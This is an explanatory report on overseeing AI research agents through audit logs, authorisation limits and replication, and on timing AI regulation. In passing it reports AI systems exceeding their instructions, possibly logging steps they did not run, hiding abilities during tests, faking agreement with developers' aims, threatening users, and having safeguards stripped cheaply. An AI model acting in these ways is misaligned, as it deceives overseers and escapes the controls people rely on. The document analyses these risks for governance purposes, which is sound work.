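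Adam shows that this is possible, since its records linked 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth to its conclusions through more than 10,000 separate units of research. A more recent example is *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), in which several AI agents measured and analysed nanoparticle structures under one scientist's general direction. Their complete message logs show who made each decision, which a sentence disclosing "AI assistance" would not.

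Millions of log entries are too many for people to read, so developers are building AI systems to read them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that trace a claim back to the code and data behind it. The developers used them to keep test data out of training and to detect forbidden downloads. They also gave one auditor 50 claims from each of three research agents to test how well it could follow each agent's records. The quality of an audit is limited by these records, which differed in structure. Kosmos provided separate notebooks for its claims, while a simpler coding agent left everything in one unstructured folder.

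However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a record doesn't guarantee that the agent ran the steps it lists. The laboratory's own equipment should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no way to edit it. *Symposium* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for whole research communities, a permanent shared history kept separate from the agents that use it. Even an honest and complete record can describe a bad experiment. The A-Lab's robots could have logged every step perfectly and still misidentified the compounds.

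*TRACE* (2026) adds rules about what people do with the records. Its five principles are to keep track of records, review work against its sources, have someone independent accept it, control when it moves to the next stage, and check that corrections worked. The last is easy to neglect, but an agent told to fix a wrong number in a table may leave the same number in the summary.

### Limits on what an agent may order or run

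Records help people find out what went wrong, but they don't prevent harm, and an agent that controls laboratory equipment can start a fire or waste a rare sample. Jimenez and colleagues call for explicit limits on what an agent is authorised to do. They consider instructions in ordinary language inadequate because agents have already gone beyond them. For example, a heater that can't exceed 80°C is a stronger safeguard than telling an agent never to heat a sample above that temperature.

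Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest that an agent's freedom should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of each action. For an agent that develops new battery materials, the rules might look like this:

| Action | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Read papers and run simulations | Nothing, up to a spending limit |
| Repeat a tested procedure with different amounts | A software check on temperatures and quantities |
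| Use a chemical that is new to the laboratory | Approval from a named scientist |
| Order a hazardous material | Approval from a named scientist, and the supplier's own checks |

The roadmap also recommends testing a procedure in a simulated laboratory first, and giving agents permissions that expire after a single use. An agent with a permanent password could use it for something nobody had in mind when they granted it.

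Cloud laboratories need their own rules. Customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry them out, perhaps in another country. Screening these requests is still largely voluntary. One proposal is for these laboratories to verify their customers and form a security consortium like the one that DNA suppliers founded in 2009. This would also help prevent the misuse of biology.

### Replication before action

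An independent replication is the nearest thing that experimental science has to Lean. If scientists repeat the tests on the 575 supported hypotheses from the larger example, and then repeat them again on those that pass, most of the false ones disappear:

| | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| After one replication | 64 | 25 | 72% |
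| After two replications | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The two rounds of replication add only about 660 tests to the original 10,000. Scientists could instead demand stronger evidence from the start by cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5%, but each original test would then need about 70% more data, and only 62% of the findings would be true. Replication does lose 29 of the 80 true findings, though larger repeat experiments would lose fewer.

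Replication works only if the repeat experiments don't share the first one's faults. Suppose 99 of the 495 false findings come from a bug in the analysis software, and every replication uses the same software. Those 99 findings will pass every replication. About 35% of the findings would be true after one replication, and a second would not raise that percentage. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues therefore want measurements that the agent doesn't control before anyone takes a high-consequence action.

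Computational research is the easiest to repeat. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI systems may already be able to replicate theoretical and computational work, because doing so requires no extra physical resources. A second agent can rerun an analysis overnight, but repeating an experiment on mice takes months and requires more animals. It would make sense to require replication before anyone acts on a finding, for example by starting a trial in patients, and to let exploratory results circulate with a clear label until then.

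### Disclosure and human authorship

Most journals ask authors to say whether they used AI, but few authors do. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed AI use. Across a larger set of journals, AI-assisted writing grew about as fast at journals with a policy on AI as at those without one. Authors have little reason to disclose something that might count against them, and journals usually can't prove that an author used AI without saying so.

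Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that research software should record AI contributions automatically. Such a record would help readers far more than a general statement that AI was used, because using AI to correct grammar is very different from using it to choose which data to exclude. But it would do little about authors who paste text from a chatbot on their phone.

Journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, because an author has to answer for the work and an AI system can't lose its job or reputation if the results turn out to be false. The rule is sound, but a human author's name helps readers only if that person has checked the work, and someone who publishes a paper a week probably hasn't. Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, instead required AI systems to be the lead authors. It received more than 300 papers and accepted 48. The organisers wanted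 to make AI contributions visible, which is a good aim, but they could have achieved it with a detailed contribution statement.

### How much to let agents decide

Supporters of greater autonomy think people are becoming the slowest part of research. King expects AI scientists to make science faster, cheaper and easier to reproduce, and notes that nature, unlike an opponent in business or war, doesn't try to deceive anyone. Frequent approvals would also make some projects impossible. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours, so approving each agent's work once an hour would have required 880,000 decisions. These approvals weren't necessary because Lean could check the result at the end.

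People who want humans to make decisions at fixed points reply that most fields have no such final check. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026), from a European federation that provides computing for research, warns that small errors build up over many steps, as they can in medical agents, and that laboratories have to decide where people should check the work. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and a person reviews its work every 20 steps, the chance of at least one error between reviews is about 18%, and a reviewer who finds one has to redo at most 20 steps. But reviews only help if reviewers notice mistakes, and the experiments with radiologists and rare targets suggest that they often miss them.

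Scientists also want to keep some work for its own sake. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, reports interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many were happy to hand over data processing, coding and paperwork, but wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, which methods it had used and which files it had opened. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. One early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. This sample, drawn from an existing network, can't represent scientists in general, but the biologist's reason is a good one, because a laboratory that stops training people will eventually have nobody able to review its agents.

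Ferreira da Silva and colleagues would give agents more freedom only as evidence of their reliability accumulates. This is a sensible rule for work that a laboratory can easily repeat, such as simulations or routine measurements, as long as the evidence comes from the same kind of task. An agent that measures batteries reliably may not be reliable with cell cultures. The evidence should also be collected again when the developer replaces the underlying model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

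A good record is a weaker argument for letting an AI agent act without approval when its actions can't be undone. After 300 runs without an accident, an agent could still cause one in every 100 runs. The same was true of Utah's prescription system after a few hundred patients. A laboratory can accept that rate for spoiled samples but not for toxic leaks, so people should have to approve irreversible actions explicitly. *Traxia* (2026), a design for a publishing platform run largely by AI agents, keeps fully autonomous research switched off until a researcher turns it on, so a missed email can't count as permission.

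## Is it better to govern early or to control later?

A laboratory can decide one action at a time what an AI agent may do without permission, but a government has to choose when to write rules for a whole technology, usually before anyone knows how it will affect people.

The choice between governing early and controlling later is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a new technology's harms to justify controlling it, but by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

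The second half of the dilemma is about power more than knowledge. Companies invest in a technology, other products come to depend on it, and people arrange their work around it, so everyone who would have to change has a reason to resist. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He also described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners expected demand to grow and built large power stations to be safe, customers used the plentiful power, and the forecast then looked correct. Competition makes entrenchment worse, because rival firms or countries try to get ahead with the same technology and stop considering alternatives.

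### The case for acting early

The knowledge needed to regulate AI has also moved into the companies that sell it. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* notes that universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but companies released all but three of the dozens of significant ones in 2022. About 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. If a government waits, its officials may therefore know much less about the products than the companies do. The products may also have many users by then, since ChatGPT reached 100 million in under two months.

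Delay is especially harmful when one failure causes others. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that a fault in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure could spread to other systems, so the harm from delay multiplies, while the burden of precautions often just adds up. Suppose damage starts at 1 unit and doubles every month, and a precaution imposes a burden of 2 units a month. After six months, the burden totals 12 units and the damage has reached 64. The paper therefore recommends that regulators act on interim test results without waiting for a precise estimate of the risk. The argument depends on how closely systems are connected, so it applies better to power grids than to an app that prescribes acne cream.

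Lawyers make a related argument from the precautionary principle, which many governments endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It holds that scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI's possible threat to human survival, and argues that opponents of regulation use the uncertainty to ignore calls for action. But the principle doesn't specify which measure a government should take.

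Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls for the earliest intervention, with governments deciding which systems are too dangerous to build. It argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because some abilities appear only after release, when users add tools or retrain the model. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide its abilities, and someone might steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release. Companies under competitive pressure are tempted to cut corners. Uber's engineers, for example, had disabled an emergency brake on the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

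The case for early rules is much stronger when the developer can't correct a mistake later. In two of the Centre's examples, Microsoft could change its Bing chatbot after it threatened some users, but Meta could not recover its LLaMA model once copies had leaked.

### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a prominent advocate of "permissionless innovation", rejects Collingridge's framing of the problem. The reference article *Collingridge dilemma* quotes him as calling the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", which is that technology changes faster than law. He also thinks Collingridge's version assumes from the start that governments should control technologies while they are young. Thierer would let people try new things by default and deal with harms as they appear, because a policy built around the worst cases also prevents the best outcomes.

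Precaution can cause harm too. The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids both action and inaction, since each carries risks. During the drug lag, for example, Americans probably died waiting for a beta blocker that regulators were right to examine carefully.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, adds that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product recalls. For the most extreme risks, he thinks detection matters more than prevention. His argument would be more convincing if existing laws gave regulators a clear right to inspect the most advanced models, but most of these laws deal with harm to customers after a sale.

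In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against drastic early action. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology changes quickly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They think safety concerns slow adoption further in fields such as medicine. They point out that Epic's sepsis model had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that came too late to be useful in a real hospital. This flaw would have been hard to find through the company's tests or a rule written in advance.

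Narayanan and Kapoor also think estimates of catastrophic risk have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents, but nobody has a record of similar AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen, so experts' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. They don't think a government should restrict people's freedom based on such estimates.

They also worry that early rules fix categories too soon. Risks vary more within an industry than between industries, so a law that treats insurance as high-risk may burden a program that only reads scanned forms. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this by exempting systems that do only narrow procedural tasks, but its 2021 draft did not provide for general-purpose models.

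Large companies may also shape early rules to suit themselves, and companies that don't exist yet can't comment on the drafts. Just Security suggests that some large companies ask for regulation partly because it would raise their competitors' costs. Rinehart's milder explanation is that companies want certainty and would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 update from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government tried to control encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way into private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. The example shows that an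 early rule can target something society will badly need, and that a government can reverse such a rule, though only after years of dispute.

### Making mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge also proposed a way to deal with his dilemma. Since nobody can forecast a technology's effects well, he wanted decision-makers to choose options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He gave four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He examined these signs in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, among other cases, and the largest AI data centres have all four.

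Collingridge relied on public criticism and on bargaining between groups with different interests, each able to block a decision. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who should take part, or how weaker groups could influence powerful companies. His approach is also less moderate than it sounds, because he wanted society to avoid decisions that it can't take in small steps. That would rule out building a mirror bacterium.

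Conditional commitments apply a similar idea to AI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop them, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) how they could appeal to people who disagree about the future. People who expect dangerous models soon will expect the promised safeguards soon, while those who think such models are decades away will expect companies to pay for little more than tests. The commitment also specifies what a company has to prepare. In Karnofsky's strict version, a developer that can't protect a dangerous model must not release or even store it, so it would probably have to pause development before finishing one.

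Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should release early versions of safeguards and then improve them, as they would with software products. Anthropic did something like this with its biology classifiers, whose flaws it could fix while the models were still fairly weak.

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that although each leading model costs more than the last, the cost of reproducing a given ability keeps falling once one developer has reached it. Often only a couple of years separate a model that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters from an equally capable one that runs on a good home computer. Keeping a dangerous ability from criminals permanently would therefore require increasingly intrusive surveillance and become less effective over time.

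Toner calls the time before an AI ability spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments know what is coming and can screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or improve vaccines. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of the most capable models and by testing models to notice dangerous abilities sooner.

Kapoor and Narayanan also favour this kind of preparation, which they call resilience, and they support better DNA screening. Their disagreement with Toner is therefore smaller than the titles of their essays suggest. But they think the gap between the best models and freely available ones is at most a few months, which would leave very little time to prepare. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and the American screening policy won't take full effect until October 2027.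 Novices performed poorly in the laboratory trial, which suggests that the buffer may have begun later than Toner thought, leaving more time to prepare.

Bullock (2026) proposes that governments build the capacity to regulate now but mostly hold off on strict rules. They would hire experts, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report risks. The first assumption of *Radical Optionality*, Bullock's longer essay with Christoph Winter, is that there is a real possibility AI will change society profoundly. Bullock acknowledges that libertarians may worry an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. But an agency with no staff or information would probably regulate worse in an emergency.

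### What the option to wait is worth

An option is a right to do something later without an obligation to do it. A firm that postpones building a factory may lose some early sales, but it avoids paying for a factory that nobody needs. Economists count this flexibility as an asset, so the expected profit from building now has to be high enough to make up for losing it. Rinehart applies the same reasoning to laws.

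However, this reasoning holds only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), about companies adopting AI, notes that an option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. People who favour early rules deny that governments have the first two, because they expect entrenchment to weaken the right to act and think some losses would have no limit.

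A simple example shows what monitoring can add. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology will cause a serious harm, and that dealing with it late would cost 150 units. A government has three choices:

- Waiting costs 15 units on average, because 10% of 150 is 15.
- An early rule costs 10 units, including the benefits it delays. It prevents the harm if it is well aimed, which has probability *a*, and otherwise does nothing. The average cost is 10 + 15(1 − *a*), or 25 − 15*a*.
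- Monitoring costs 3 units. If the harm is coming, monitoring triggers the same 10-unit rule in time with probability *r*, and the rule is then well aimed. Otherwise the government pays the full 150. The average cost is 3 + 0.1 × [10*r* + 150(1 − *r*)], or 18 − 14*r*.

The early rule is cheaper than waiting only if *a*, which measures how well the rule is aimed, is above two-thirds. Monitoring with a reliability (*r*) of 0.8 costs 6.8 units, less than even a perfectly aimed early rule. This is because the government pays for an early rule whether or not the danger is real, but pays for a rule triggered by monitoring in fewer than one case in ten. Monitoring is cheaper than waiting whenever *r* is above about 0.21.

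The result changes if the harm is ten times as great. The government could also combine the two approaches by passing an early rule, monitoring anyway, and passing a second rule if the first turns out to be poorly targeted.

| Policy | Average cost if late harm costs 150 | Average cost if late harm costs 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15 | 150 |
| Early rule (*a* = 0.6) | 16 | 70 |
| Monitoring (*r* = 0.8) | 6.8 | 33.8 |
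| Early rule and monitoring | 14.5 | 25.3 |

A rule with a 60% chance of being well aimed is a waste of money for the smaller harm. It is worth having for the larger one, but only in addition to monitoring.

The model leaves out false alarms. If monitoring also triggered the rule in 30% of the cases where no harm was coming, the loss under monitoring would rise from 6.8 to 9.5 units. Delay matters more, because if regulators detect the danger 80% of the time but pass the rule soon enough in only half of those cases, *r* is 0.4 and the loss rises to 12.4 units. An early rule would then produce a smaller loss if *a* were above 0.84.

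The 10% chance of harm is also uncertain. With a reliability of 0.8, monitoring is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 2.7%, and expert estimates that differ by orders of magnitude could easily fall on both sides of that figure. The averages also don't show who is affected. Patients may bear most of the burden of an early rule, while the people it protects from harm might never have used the technology.

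Finally, the example assumes that a government can detect danger without letting many people use the technology. Gans (2024) considers the case where regulators learn about harms only from real use. Faster adoption then usually makes sense because it reveals the harms sooner, especially if people can stop using the technology afterwards. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about the risks over time and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Each result seems right for a different kind of product. Regulators could learn how people use Utah's prescription service only from real patients, but scientists could study gene splicing under containment.

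### How fast capabilities arrive

The best recent evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on November 5, 2026. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests until October 2025, and about 29 points a year since then. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

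METR concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. It guessed that AI's contribution to research now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR acknowledged how uncertain this estimate is, so it can't support strong conclusions.

Forecasters nevertheless reacted strongly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. This is the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may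 arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

These forecasts change quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and in July they raised this to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group thought AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. A law that took effect on a date from any of these forecasts would have looked badly timed within months, which is a good reason to tie rules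 to capabilities instead.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a significant factor in the company's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). The October report seems the better evidence because it gave measurements, while Kavukcuoglu had a reason to make the company sound impressive. Even so, steady progress at Google doesn't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

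If METR is right, companies now make more progress before a law takes effect than they used to. The EU postponed its first high-risk duties by 16 months. At 1.9 times the old rate, a company would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 30 months.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that progress in a laboratory is not the same as impact on the world. They are largely right about medicine, since rentosertib's Phase 3 trial still has to follow patients for 52 weeks however quickly AI improves. But they concede in their 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. An AI company that uses its own model for research doesn't have to wait either. The argument from speed is therefore much stronger for misuse and for AI research than for hospital software.

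The two camps were closer in 2025. In their joint piece, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that AI would keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, unless a much more general form of AI came first. The forecasters now expect this more general AI soon.

### Whether the harm can be undone

Early restrictions are easier to justify when a release can't be undone, even if they hinder some useful research. Utah can end a prescription pilot, and a hospital can switch off software that performs badly, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or a virus that has started to spread.

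Delay can do permanent harm too, because patients can die waiting for a drug to be approved. Still, the deaths from an overcautious rule stop when the government lifts it, whereas a self-replicating organism would keep doing damage after everyone had recognised the mistake. That difference justifies more caution about biological weapons than about new medicines.

Experience with older technologies may make AI look easier to govern than it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a study of Collingridge's dilemma in practice, finds that societies have found it harder to manage risks that depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, or that come from broad and poorly defined abilities. General-purpose AI has both features. Gene splicing in the 1970s was a risk from scientific research itself, which the study puts in a different category from these harder cases.

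### Whether warning signs are reliable

Waiting, conditional commitments and adaptation buffers all depend on someone noticing danger in time. Karnofsky describes how a test can make a model look weaker than it is, because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it, or stronger, because it had seen similar questions in training. He suggests leaving a margin by starting safeguards when a model gets close to a dangerous ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2025.

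A warning sign can also appear without anyone acting on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes promises that people might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if a model seemed to fake agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, and companies kept developing them. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had made those promises and triggers are easy to choose with hindsight. But Anthropic did promise not to train more powerful models without guaranteed safeguards, and it dropped that promise in February 2026.

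The reliability *r* in the example therefore has to include both accurate testing and willingness to act on the results. An outside body with the power to apply the safeguard would help, because it wouldn't lose sales by doing so. It would need staff who understand the tests, which is a reason to start hiring before the danger is clear.

Tests before release also can't reveal every harm. For example, a gradual decline in a symptom checker's accuracy will show up only if hospitals share what happened to its users.

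### Whether rules get revised

The case for waiting is stronger if early rules are hard to remove. The NIH could relax its gene-splicing rules within a few years because they weren't law. Changing Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, however, would have needed a vote in Parliament on a subject that most politicians would rather avoid.

Collingridge's four signs are useful for judging rules as well as technologies, because laws can also become entrenched. The high-risk part of the AI Act took years to prepare, covers a whole continent, requires companies to invest in compliance, and depends on standards bodies and authorities that mostly didn't exist. Companies that have paid to comply may defend the rule because it keeps out competitors that haven't.

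Rules can also be too easy to change, which gives companies little reason to spend money on safeguards that may not be required after the next election. President Trump ended the 2024 framework for DNA screening by revoking one order, and suppliers then spent 18 months unsure what the government expected of them.

A fixed review date in a law avoids some of both problems, provided the existing rule stays in force until lawmakers replace it. If the rule expires automatically, opponents only have to delay the vote, and companies may wait rather than comply. Automatic expiry works better for waivers like Utah's, because the company that wants to continue then has to produce the evidence.
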